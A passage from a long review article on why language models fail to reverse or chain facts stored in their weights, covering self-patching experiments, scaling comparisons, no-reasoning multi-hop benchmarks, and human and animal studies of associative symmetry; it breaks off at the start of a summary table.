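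They also tracked models over time as they trained on only the facts behind a single question. In 26 Llama runs, the model eventually answered the two-hop question reliably. When the model had just memorized the facts, copying could already produce the right answer in 73% of these runs, while the unaided model could answer in only 12%. In 43 such Qwen runs, the figures were 63% and 5%. The researchers suggest that once a model recalls its training answers, the loss is so low that training no longer pushes the information into further layers. These runs are weaker evidence than the table, because a model trained on two facts has few answers to choose from and could often be right by repeating one of them.

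### Why the best copy is an upper bound

The last column is an upper limit because the researchers found the right pair of layers by checking each result against the correct answer. A 28-layer network has 784 pairs to try, and some of them might produce the right answer by luck.

As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted vectors from an unrelated question. This raised the three Qwen models' accuracy on the biomedical questions from 8–12% to 15–19%, so some of the gain comes from just disturbing the network. The control may also understate the effect of luck, since it tried each layer once instead of every pair of layers.

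Other controls give stronger evidence that the copied vectors carry the fact. In about 500 Qwen runs that had memorized the facts but never answered the two-hop question, copying the vectors for the first entity succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token. Copying vectors from a prompt that asked only for the first fact also worked, and its effect across pairs of layers correlated with that of copying within the two-hop question (*r* = 0.80).

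### Training the middle layers to match the late ones

Dai and colleagues also built the idea into fine-tuning, which removes the need to choose layers for each question. Their method adds a second term to the loss:

extra loss = |*h*(middle) − *h*(late)|² / |*h*(late)|²

Here *h*(middle) and *h*(late) are the vectors for the fact's first entity halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. Training treats the late vector as fixed and moves the middle one toward it.

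The extra loss raised two-hop accuracy from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 9.6% to 18.7% in two Qwen models, and from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7% in two Llama models. Recall of single facts stayed about the same. Applying the same loss to the tokens just before the entity did not help, and aligning two late layers helped little.

These gains are real but small compared with those from copying, even though the training aligned the layers. On the two-hop questions, it reduced the relative distance between the two vectors from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001. If that mismatch were the whole problem, removing it should have helped much more. Different facts may need different pairs of layers, or much of the gain from copying may depend on picking the best pair after seeing the answer. The results support the view that misplaced information causes some two-hop failures, but they leave most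 unexplained.

### Learning a form of question before learning the fact

A model may also store a fact in the right direction but fail to retrieve it because of how the prompt ends. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning a fact from learning to answer a kind of prompt. They fine-tuned a 410-million-weight Pythia model in two stages, using invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, one version of the model trained on 1,000 facts as plain statements, and another trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and an instruction. In the second stage, both versions trained on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements such as "The capital of X is Y."

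Because the second stage was identical, any difference in how the models recalled the new facts must come from the first. Only the first prompt in this table has a form that appeared in training:

| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
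| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Practice with several forms helped a lot on some prompts, only a little on others, and slightly hurt the last one. It mostly helped prompts that shared wording with a practiced form. Practice helped even when the facts in the first stage were false. On the second and third prompts, the average was 98.5% after practice with correct capitals, 68.1% with wrong ones, and 94.4% with currencies.

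The model trained only on statements had learned the new capitals, as the first row shows. Its failures came from the last step before the answer. When Jang and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of "- Capital of X:" with those from the end of "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement cut it from 99.7% to 2.3%. Much of the effect came from a single direction in the activations, and adding it raised accuracy on the list prompt to 92.1%. A direction calculated from birth years worked almost as well for capitals.

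The researchers could also change later recall without changing the training sentences. While the model trained on the new facts, they shifted the activations just before each answer toward those that a prompt with a colon would produce. After training, with no further shifting, the model completed "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time. Training without the shift gave 2.4%, and training with a random shift gave 10.0%.

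Commercial models seem less sensitive to wording. Across 104 statistical tests on 13 models, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and natural rephrasings. Jang's results would predict this, because commercial models have probably had far more practice with different kinds of question. Jang and colleagues expect sensitivity to wording to depend on model size, pretraining and instruction tuning.

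### Two copies of English

Changing the tokens can separate facts even more completely than changing the order of a sentence. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (September 2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. They gave every token in the vocabulary a duplicate with a different ID number, and wrote half the training text with each set. The two copies had the same grammar, meanings and division into tokens, but no tokens in common.

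The researchers added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each copy. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy in copy 1 = α + β₁ × (appearances in copy 1) + β₂ × (appearances in copy 2)

The transfer score is 100 × β₂ / β₁. It is 100% if an appearance in the other copy has as much effect as one in the same copy, and 0% if it has no effect. The score was −2.6% for a model with 360 million weights and −1.5% for one with 7 billion. The researchers attribute negative scores to noise, so neither model showed transfer. The models had learned similar structures for the two sets of tokens, but had not matched each token with its twin.

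Sharing part of each token's input vector with its twin restored the transfer. With 20% of the vector shared, the score was 8.6%, and with 50% it was 82.7%. When the twins started with identical vectors that training could then change, the score was 78.6%. Using the same tokens for both copies did not help when the researchers scrambled which word each token stood for.

The total failure is less surprising given that no sentence mixed the two copies and nothing in the text showed that two tokens meant the same thing. But mixed text helped little with real languages. In the smaller model, replacing some words with translations raised the transfer score between English and Arabic from 0.9% to only 2.2%. Writing Arabic with English tokens, one word at a time, raised it to 12.6%.

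The result means that the key for a fact depends on the vectors the network builds from particular tokens, rather than on an abstract idea of the company. Another name for the company leads to the fact only if the network gives it a similar vector. Gaber and colleagues point out that a model which learns the same fact separately in each language uses capacity twice, and that adjusting its answers later does not recover that capacity.

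### Does recall in one direction show that a fact is stored?

Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish missing facts from inaccessible ones in commercial models. They called a fact encoded if the model could supply it when shown the original passage, and known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two forward and two reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. When they reasoned first, they still could not recall 11% to 12%.

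Reasoning helped much more when the fact was encoded. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model did not know directly, but only 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. For Gemini 3 Pro, obscure facts were nearly as likely to be encoded as popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%) but much less likely to be recalled (63.3% against 84.6%).

The researchers conclude that most errors in leading models come from recall. That is convincing for forward questions, but for reverse questions it depends on what counts as one fact, because completing a passage from left to right shows only that the forward entry exists. If the reverse is a separate entry, a model can pass the test for encoding and still lack what a reverse question needs. Reasoning could then help by proposing names and checking them, without retrieving a reverse entry. Even in the forward direction,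 a model that recalls a fact can't always build on it, as the inert facts in Mehri and Schütze's tests show.

### A missing entry or a missing route

A wrong answer can therefore come from an entry missing from the weights, a stored fact that reaches the wrong layers, or a prompt whose last words don't trigger the lookup. The best evidence that reversal and chaining fail for different reasons is how training on other facts affects each of them.

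Practice with a form of question carries over to new facts, even when the practice answers are wrong. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that practice with reversing facts mostly doesn't help models reverse new ones. If models failed at reversal only because the form of the question was unfamiliar, that practice should have worked, as practice did for Jang's questions about capitals, where models always had to recall the fact in the same direction as in training.

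The failure to chain facts is closer to a routing problem, at least in part. Copying a model's own vectors between layers recovers some two-hop answers, and so does reusing a network's layers, because both let the model use an existing forward entry at another depth. Neither method would create an entry that leads from a film to its director.

Nobody has yet made the most direct comparison. Dai and colleagues tested self-patching on chained questions and on questions about what two facts share, but not on reversals. If the reverse entry is missing, copying vectors within "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" should produce Barrington's name no more often than copying vectors from an unrelated question, given the same number of attempts. If it produced his name clearly more often, the weights would hold a usable reverse link, and the reversal curse would also be partly a problem of routing.

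## Does the gap shrink as models get larger?

The gap has not closed for new facts as models have grown. Fine-tuned models with 350 million to 175 billion weights all failed to reverse invented facts. Larger models are better at using facts in their prompts, so the gap between prompt and weights can grow with size. On real facts, the leading models of 2026 do much better than those of 2023, but they differ from the older models in several ways.

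### What "larger" can mean

A larger model may have more weights or have been trained on more text. People also loosely call a model more powerful when it writes more reasoning before it answers. These three changes should have different effects on how well a model answers reversed questions.

Adding weights lets a network store more facts, but the next-token loss on "A is B" still has no term for predicting A from B. A larger training set is more likely to include a document that states the fact in the other order, which trains the missing prediction. With more written reasoning, the model can propose a name, recall what it knows about that name and compare the result with the question, so each recall runs in the trained direction.

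A new commercial model usually brings all of these changes, and its developer rarely publishes its size, so comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 can't show which change mattered. The clearest comparisons use families of models that a developer trained in the same way at several sizes.

### New facts taught by fine-tuning

Berglund and colleagues made such a comparison with GPT-3. For each of the four sizes, the table averages their log-probabilities for the right name and a random name over three runs:

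| Weights | Right name | Random name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.6 | −10.0 | −0.6 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.4 | −9.6 | −0.8 |
| 175 billion | −13.6 | −13.4 | −0.2 |

The difference is slightly negative at every size. It would become positive and grow if larger models had begun to learn the reverse link. The largest model's averages are low because of one run in which both names scored about −19. Its other two runs look like those of the smaller models.

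The researchers chose the learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model and used the same settings for the others, so these settings may not have been the best ones for the larger models. They avoided this problem in their experiment with reversed instructions by tuning the settings separately for Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. All three sizes failed in the reverse direction.

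Size helped a little more with chaining two new facts, though not consistently. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, two-hop accuracy rose with size on biomedical facts but not on academic ones. Before fine-tuning, the larger models could recall no more of the facts than the smaller ones.

The number of facts made little difference either. When the researchers taught a Qwen model between 10 and 10,000 facts, it always recalled nearly all of them, but its two-hop accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% with 100 or more facts. Accuracy was higher with 10 facts, but that test had only five questions, and the model answered two correctly.

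In another set of runs, each model learned only the facts behind a single question. Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights correctly answered 33% and 32% of the two-hop questions. These runs used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Training all the weights instead raised the scores to 59% and 61%. For Qwen, the training method affected scores far more than doubling the model's size did, but the two Llama models in the same test scored about 30% with either method.

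These models are small by current standards and span only an eightfold range of sizes, so results could still improve at a much larger scale. The best evidence against this is that GPT-4o, a commercial model of undisclosed size, scored no better than chance in the two-hop tests by Balesni and colleagues when both facts were invented.

### Facts in the prompt

Even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse nearly every fact when its prompt contained only that fact, so larger models could hardly do better on this easy test. On harder tests, size does have an effect.

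Lampinen and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B on their invented animal hierarchy. Prompting usually works better than plain fine-tuning, but on some tests, including syllogisms, it worked worse for the smaller model.

The researchers point out that this fits earlier evidence that small models learn poorly from their prompts. If prompting improves faster with size than fine-tuning does, the gap widens even though neither gets worse. Comparing two models can suggest that the gap widens, but it can't show how quickly.

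Small models also struggled with prompted facts in a two-hop test of pretrained models that Allen-Zhu describes in a November 2026 installment of *Physics of Language Models*. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, answered about 50% correctly. Most of their advantage over guessing vanished when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text, and no other kind of network in the test did reliably better than guessing.

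The largest open models do far better. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, with written reasoning switched off. The researchers built chains of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as the director of *Jaws* and that director's year of birth. In one version, the prompt stated the facts with an invented name for every entity and mixed them with 16 decoy chains. In the other, the facts were only in the model's weights, and the researchers kept a chain only if the model correctly answered a separate question about each fact.

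DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three of the strongest open models, answered every two-hop question correctly from the prompt. They answered only 37% to 64% correctly from their weights, even though they knew both facts. At four hops, Kimi still scored 81% from the prompt, while no model scored above 12% from its weights. The gap is large even in models thousands of times the size of the smallest GPT-3.

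The models did better on longer chains when they could use both the prompt and their weights. With six facts to combine, they scored 4% to 29% from the prompt alone, 2% to 6% from the weights alone, and 36% to 71% when the prompt stated the facts under their real names.

But size had not made the models good at every kind of prompted inference. When Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random network in the prompt, the three models could nearly always name a direct neighbor of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Each network had 50 to 60 points with about three links each, so a random guess would be right roughly one time in seven, and the lowest scores were no better than that. The other 12 models showed the same pattern. This task is harder than following a chain because the model has to search several branches and leave out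 the direct neighbors.

### Early tests of two-hop recall

The first test of whether size helps models chain facts used real facts. In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose separate parts it can answer. Larger models improved faster on the separate parts than on the combined questions, so the gap did not shrink. Zhang and colleagues note that later studies found such failures vary a good deal between subjects and settings.

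Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, suggested an explanation. They examined each hop separately in three sizes of Llama 2, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

For the first hop, they replaced another song title with "Superstition" and checked whether the network's internal activations pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. For the second, they nudged the activations toward Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the model made no use of the bridge entity, either test would succeed about half the time. The table gives the success rate at the best layer, and the number of question types, out of 52, with a success rate above 80%:

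| Llama 2 weights | First hop | Types above 80% | Second hop | Types above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 18 | 64% | 10 |
| 13 billion | 72% | 25 | 65% | 7 |
| 70 billion | 78% | 34 | 61% | 5 |

The larger models were better at identifying Stevie Wonder but no better at using that to find his mother. This could explain why the compositionality gap stayed the same. The result also fits the later finding that a standard transformer needs a separate copy of a fact to use it as a second hop, since extra weights don't create that copy unless training rewards it. Yang and colleagues examined one layer at a time, so they may have underestimated how often the models combine facts. The three models they tested are also several generations old.

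### Two-hop and three-hop recall in recent models

Ryan Greenblatt's tests in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* show clear progress since then. The questions join facts through a number, such as "What is the motto of the 35th state to join the US?" Greenblatt left out steps that a model could take almost without looking anything up, such as getting from "17th US president" to Andrew Johnson. Always giving the same answer would score under 5% at best.

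| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four hops. That steep decline fits Yao and colleagues' finding that small models trained from scratch need more layers and several times as much training data for each extra hop.

Size is only one possible reason for the differences between these models. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini also depended on the numbers from 1 to 300 that Greenblatt wrote after each question. Without them, Opus 4 scored 17% on two hops and Gemini scored 18% on three hops. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more tokens to process before it responds, so they work somewhat like extra reasoning time.

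Scores also depended on which facts were tested. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Models were better at adding up several separately recalled numbers than at following a chain of the same number of facts. This matches the earlier result on comparing two people's ages, where a network can look up both facts at the same time.

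OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten questions, and told both models to answer at once. In one group of questions, the model had to find a city, identify the inventor whose name its airport bears, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Describing the city less directly added steps:

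| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The questions were new, so Astra can't have memorized their answers, though it may have skipped some steps. Subramani ran each question 20 to 50 times and describes the study as informal.

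The improvement may not come from size. Astra is a looped transformer, so it can look up a stored fact on more than one pass. Subramani suspects that this explains much of the gain. OpenAI attributes the gain to greater intelligence, but Subramani finds that unconvincing because OpenAI gives no mechanism. If looping is the cause, the gain shouldn't carry over to reversal, because looping doesn't add a link from B to A.

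Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured a broader trend on 43 benchmarks. It estimates how long a person needs for the tasks that each model can do half the time without writing any reasoning. This was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it has doubled about once a year since 2019. According to Subramani, early indications put GPT-6 Astra at around 30 minutes. The benchmarks cover many kinds of task, so the trend shows that models compute more within the network, but it doesn't show that they recall facts in new directions.

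### Why better scores on real facts don't show reversal

The recent test most like Berglund's questions about celebrities and their parents is the one by Calderon and colleagues on facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 did only 9 points worse when the questions were reversed. This looks like a large improvement on GPT-4, but models can get better at such questions without learning to reverse facts.

Suppose that nine out of ten sentences about a celebrity's parent put the celebrity first, and that the order of each sentence is independent of the others. The chance that the training text contains at least one sentence in the other order is

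1 − 0.9ⁿ

where *n* is the number of sentences. This is 10% for a fact stated once, 65% for a fact stated 10 times and 99.5% for a fact stated 50 times. As the training text grows, a model that never reverses anything would answer more and more reverse questions, just by recalling sentences that already had the right order. Berglund and colleagues made the same point when they warned that large and varied training sets may mask the failure.

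Making a model larger could have a similar effect even if the training text stayed the same. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of facts about scholarly publications follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithms of model size and of how often the topic appears in training. The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Larger models mainly gained on rarely cited work. A large model may therefore remember a fact that its training text states only once in the reversed order, while a smaller model forgets it, and this would look like a better ability to reverse facts.

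Calderon and colleagues compared models of different sizes in one family, Google's Gemma 3. The model with 1 billion weights failed to complete 85% of the facts even when it was shown the original passage up to the answer. With 27 billion weights, this fell to 23%. Meanwhile, the share of facts that a model could complete in the passage but not recall in every form of question rose, peaking at 40% when the models answered without reasoning. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because only facts a model has stored can count toward this share. But the larger models stored many more facts and still couldn't use all of them in both directions.

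Written reasoning narrowed the directional gap more clearly, raising GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones. This helps users, but it doesn't show that training stored the reverse link. In Chaudhry and colleagues' Gemini 2.5 Flash experiment, a model that reasoned about invented facts still did much worse on strict reversals than one with the facts in its prompt.

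### The experiment that would settle it

The direct test is to fine-tune a current leading model on invented facts, each stated in one order only, and then ask for them in the other order. Balesni and colleagues ran the equivalent test for two-hop questions on GPT-4o. For reversal, the evidence on invented facts comes mostly from models much smaller or older than the leading ones of 2026.

An experiment to isolate the effect of size would need at least three sizes of one model family, trained on the same data, with training settings tuned separately for each size. It should confirm that no model can state the facts beforehand and that every model learns them in the forward direction. A second group of facts, stated in both orders, would show that the models can answer reversed questions when their training includes the reverse order.

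The test should compare the log-probability of the right name with that of wrong names the model was trained to produce equally often. Otherwise, a bias toward certain names could distort the result, as it did in Lampinen's forced-choice test. Berglund's comparison used 30 facts for each run. With 3,000, the random error in the average would be about ten times smaller, so the test could detect a much weaker link.

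Each model should answer in three conditions: immediately, after written reasoning, and with the facts in its prompt. If larger models, but not smaller ones, give the right name a higher probability than the wrong ones when answering immediately, then size helps a model learn the reverse of a fact. If scores improve with size only when the facts are in the prompt, the gap is widening. If the reverse scores improve only with written reasoning, the reasoning is making up for a reverse link the model hasn't learned.

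Fine-tuning on short sentences may still underestimate what a model learns in pretraining. A developer could avoid this by adding the invented facts to the pretraining text for models of several sizes, as Gaber and colleagues did when they tested whether facts carry over between two copies of English. They could also vary how many times each fact appears while keeping every mention in the same order.

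## Do people and animals reverse what they learn?

People usually reverse simple pairs they have learned, while most other animals do so weakly or not at all. Berglund and colleagues began their paper by saying that anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Golovneva and colleagues called learning such rules from a few examples "an elementary function of human intelligence". When Berglund and colleagues asked whether people also have a reversal curse, they cited studies of people reciting lists backward. Experiments on word pairs are a closer match to "A is B", and they mostly support the view that people can reverse what they learn.

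### Word pairs

In a paired-associate experiment, people study pairs of unrelated words, such as "despair" and "pupil". They then see one word of a pair and try to recall the other. A forward test shows the word that came first, and a backward test shows the word that came second. For decades psychologists disagreed about what people store. Some thought that people form two separate links, one in each direction. Gestalt psychologists thought that people join the two words into a single unit, which either word can bring back.

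In *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, Kahana (2002) tested 15 students on lists of 12 pairs. Each pair appeared on a screen for two seconds, and the student read it aloud from left to right. Some pairs appeared once, others three or five times. The students then matched visual patterns, so that they couldn't keep the last few pairs in mind, and took a recall test.

| Times the pair appeared | Recalled forward | Recalled backward |
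|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 71.8% |

Overall, the students recalled 56.9% of the pairs forward and 56.5% backward. Most earlier experiments had also found little or no difference.

Equal averages don't rule out separate links, which could be equally strong on average and still differ for any one pair. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice, half of them in the same direction both times and half in opposite directions. For each student, Kahana measured how well the two results agreed with a statistic called Yule's Q:

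Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

Here *a* is the number of pairs that the student recalled on both tests, *d* is the number recalled on neither, and *b* and *c* are the numbers recalled on only one of them. Q is 0 when the two results are unrelated and close to 1 when they nearly always agree. It averaged 0.88 for pairs tested twice in the same direction and 0.91 for pairs tested in opposite directions. So recalling a pair in one direction predicted recalling it in the other about as well as it predicted recalling it again in the same direction.

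Aenugu and Huber warn that such results can make memory look symmetric when it isn't, because a person with a good memory does well on both tests. Calculating Q separately for each student removes that problem, but differences in difficulty between pairs could still have raised both figures. The evidence that people store each pair as a single unit is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can recall in both directions.

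The students also had advantages that a language model lacks during training. They saw both words at once and knew they could be tested in either direction, so they could practice the reverse on purpose. They learned only pairs of words, with no relation such as "director of" to reverse.

### The same mathematics as a feed-forward layer

Psychologists' models of memory use the same matrices as the key-value account of how transformers store facts. If the perpendicular unit vectors **a** and **b** stand for the two words, a memory with only forward links stores the matrix **b****a**ᵀ. Like a feed-forward entry, this matrix recalls **b** from **a** but not **a** from **b**. Kahana points out that such a memory needs a second matrix, **a****b**ᵀ, for backward recall.

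A memory that joins the pair into one unit stores this instead:

(**a** + **b**)(**a** + **b**)ᵀ = **a****a**ᵀ + **b****b**ᵀ + **b****a**ᵀ + **a****b**ᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by either word's vector gives **a** + **b**, the whole pair. The matrix's first two terms link each word to itself, much like the identity statements that Ma and colleagues added to their training data, and its last term is the reverse link. In *An Autoassociative Neural Network Model of Paired-Associate Learning*, Rizzuto and Kahana fitted a more general network to human data. It matched the data best when the strengths of the forward and backward links were highly correlated.

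### When people do better in one direction

Kahana's review also describes conditions that make recall stronger in one direction. In one common procedure, learners repeatedly see the first word of a pair and have to say the second before it appears. This makes the second word easier to produce, so forward recall improves more than backward recall. The fine-tuned Gemini model in the study by Lampinen and colleagues similarly favored names it had been trained to produce.

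Concrete nouns are also better cues than abstract ones, and nouns are better cues than adjectives, whichever word people studied first.

Heavy practice can make people faster in one direction. In a 1970 experiment by Waugh, people who already knew their pairs well answered forward questions 15 times and got faster over the first five or six rounds. When the questions switched direction, they slowed to nearly their original speed. They could still answer, so the practice had affected their speed more than their ability to recall the pairs. Kahana notes that forward and backward recall of pairs typically differ by less than 10%.

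### Reciting a list backward

Reciting a sequence backward is harder than recalling one word when given another, because the person has to produce every item in an order they have never practiced. Priftis, Gasparre and colleagues (2025), in *Digit span and Bisyllabic non‐word span*, tested 225 healthy Italian adults on lists of spoken digits. The longest list participants could repeat averaged 5.30 digits forward and 4.54 backward. About 15% did better backward.

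The difference in speed is larger. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *How do we perform backward serial recall?*, timed people reciting digit lists that they recalled correctly. Each digit took about 0.49 seconds forward and 0.83 seconds backward. Only two of 24 participants showed signs of using the strategy that is a popular explanation for this, which is to run through the list from the start each time and say the last item not yet said. Most reported a mixture of strategies.

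For a sequence of positions on a screen, the times were nearly the same in both directions, about 0.50 and 0.55 seconds per item. Norris and colleagues suggest that memory for speech keeps the order in which people have to understand it, while memory for places must also help them retrace a path. How hard it is to go backward therefore depends on the material, and the difficulty doesn't show that people fail to reverse a single fact. Digit recall is better compared with the test in which GPT-4 was given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* and had to produce the one before it, which it almost never could.

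### Monkeys and people in a scanner

Many animals can learn that an arbitrary sign goes with an object. It is less clear whether an animal trained to go from the object to the sign can then go from the sign to the object. Ai, a chimpanzee known for learning numerals and other symbols, at first needed explicit training in both directions.

Animals might understand a reversed pair and still fail a test because they don't know what the experimenter wants. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by looking for signs of surprise in the brain instead of asking for an answer. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and volume that indicate brain activity.

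People and macaque monkeys first watched short videos that paired objects with invented spoken words. Each pair always came in the same order, and each item lasted 0.7 seconds, with a short gap between them. In the scanner, some trials broke the pairings. If the brain had learned that object 1 goes with word 1, it should respond more strongly to object 1 followed by word 2 than to the correct pair. The important trials reversed the order, with half of the pairings right and half wrong.

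The 31 people showed the surprise response in both directions, across a wide network of brain areas. The two monkeys showed no sign of learning after the first three days. After two more weeks and about 960 presentations of each pair, their brains responded to broken pairings in the learned order but not in the reversed one. A second experiment replaced the words with abstract shapes and linked some objects to larger rewards. Three monkeys then learned within three days and again showed surprise only in the learned order, while 24 people showed it in both. Those people also rated the correct reversed pairs as almost as familiar as the pairs they had watched, although the reversed ones had been rare.

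The study included 55 people but only four monkeys, so it can't establish what all macaques do. The people had also spent a lifetime using words and symbols, which might explain why they differed from the monkeys. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues think schooling is an unlikely explanation because infants of about five months showed similar responses in an earlier experiment.

### Animals that partly succeed

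Chartier and Fagot (2022), in *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, found that animals can partly learn a relation and still fail a test of it. Twenty baboons learned on touch screens to choose shape B after seeing shape A, until they were right at least 80% of the time. The researchers then reversed the task, so that the baboons saw B and had to choose A. In the first 40 trials, they chose correctly 54.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

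The result was clearer for the pair that each baboon had learned better. The baboons scored 66% on that pair, and 17 of the 20 were right on the first trial, before any reward could teach them the answer. When the researchers rewarded the opposite pairing, the baboons scored 32.5% and needed about 280 trials to reach 50%. The old pairing evidently interfered, which could happen only if they had learned something in reverse.

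Clear evidence that other animals reverse what they learn is rare. Chartier and Fagot cite reviews of 40 studies, of which seven found unambiguous evidence of reversal, two in sea lions and five in pigeons. All seven had given the animals extra training, usually in matching each item with itself. *Spontaneous establishing of cross-modal stimulus equivalence in a beluga whale* describes a beluga named Nack that passed a reversal test with new objects and no rewards, but Nack had taken similar tests before.

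The extra training resembles the remedy that Ma and colleagues proposed for language models. One explanation, by the psychologist Peter Urcuioli, is that a pigeon treats a picture it sees first and the same picture offered as an answer as two different things. On this view, matching the picture with itself connects the two. Wang and Sun's binding account of the reversal curse is much the same, with a model treating a name it reads and the same name when it predicts it as different things. The training doesn't always work in animals, and the plain identity statements failed in Llama.

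### People reverse even when they shouldn't

Chartier and Fagot also questioned the human evidence. They reviewed 37 studies and concluded that nearly all had either shown the paired items together or given instructions that hinted at two-way links. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, designed a test to address these objections.

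Participants learned by trial and error which color pattern to choose for each object and which object to choose for each pattern. The researchers arranged the answers so that no pair was correct in both directions. If the right answer for object 5 was pattern 5, the right answer for pattern 5 was some other object. On "conflict" trials, object 5 appeared as a wrong option for pattern 5, so anyone who had formed the reverse link would be tempted to choose it.

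Accuracy was 54% on conflict trials and 71% on the others. With a one-second gap between the first picture and the options, the figures were 58% and 75%. Across the two groups, 37 of 40 people did worse on the conflict trials. In an earlier version of the task, four pigeons showed no such effect.

Reversing gave the participants wrong answers. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues point out that it can also be a logical error. If A always comes before B, seeing B doesn't prove that A came first, since B might also follow something else. People who reverse "A is B" may therefore be following a general habit of linking things both ways, rather than reasoning that identity is symmetric. The habit is useful for language, because people need to get from a word to its meaning and from a meaning to its word.

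### A fast memory and a slow one

The theory of complementary learning systems may be a human parallel to facts in context and facts in weights. James McClelland, who later co-wrote the Gemini comparison, proposed it with Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly in 1995. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual episodes and keeps them distinct. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes a little with each experience and gradually builds general knowledge. The hippocampus can replay old episodes so that the neocortex can keep learning from them.

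The theory explains why a brain would need both. In a simulation, the researchers taught a small network about plants and animals, then taught it about the penguin, a bird that can't fly. When they trained it only on the penguin facts, it lost some of what it knew about other animals. When they mixed the new facts with old ones, it learned about penguins more slowly but kept its earlier knowledge.

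The machine-learning paper *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* draws a similar comparison for learning in the weights. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues treat retrieved documents as an episodic memory that complements the weights. Augmented fine-tuning also resembles replay, because a model draws conclusions from text in its prompt and then trains on them.

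The parallel is imperfect, since a hippocampal memory can last for years, while a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation. In that respect a prompt is more like human short-term memory, which, Priftis and colleagues note, can stay intact in people with severe amnesia. But short-term memory holds only about five digits, far less than a context window.

The theory also doesn't explain the reversal curse. It distinguishes fast learning from slow learning, but masked training is slow too and can produce models that answer in both directions.

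Replay could help explain why people differ from models. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues note that the hippocampus replays sequences both forward and in reverse, and suggest that this mechanism may have spread to the brain areas that people use for symbols. If so, replay would provide the human brain with something like the reversed training text that Golovneva and colleagues gave their models. This is still a hypothesis, and other animals also replay sequences in both directions.

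Most tests of word pairs take place minutes after study, so under the theory they mainly test the fast system. Facts in a model's weights are more like knowledge that people have built up slowly, and these experiments provide much less evidence about that kind of knowledge. Waugh's results suggest that long practice in one direction makes people's recall more one-directional, though the baboons reversed their best-learned pairs more readily.

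### How large the asymmetries are

| Test | Learned direction | Reverse direction |
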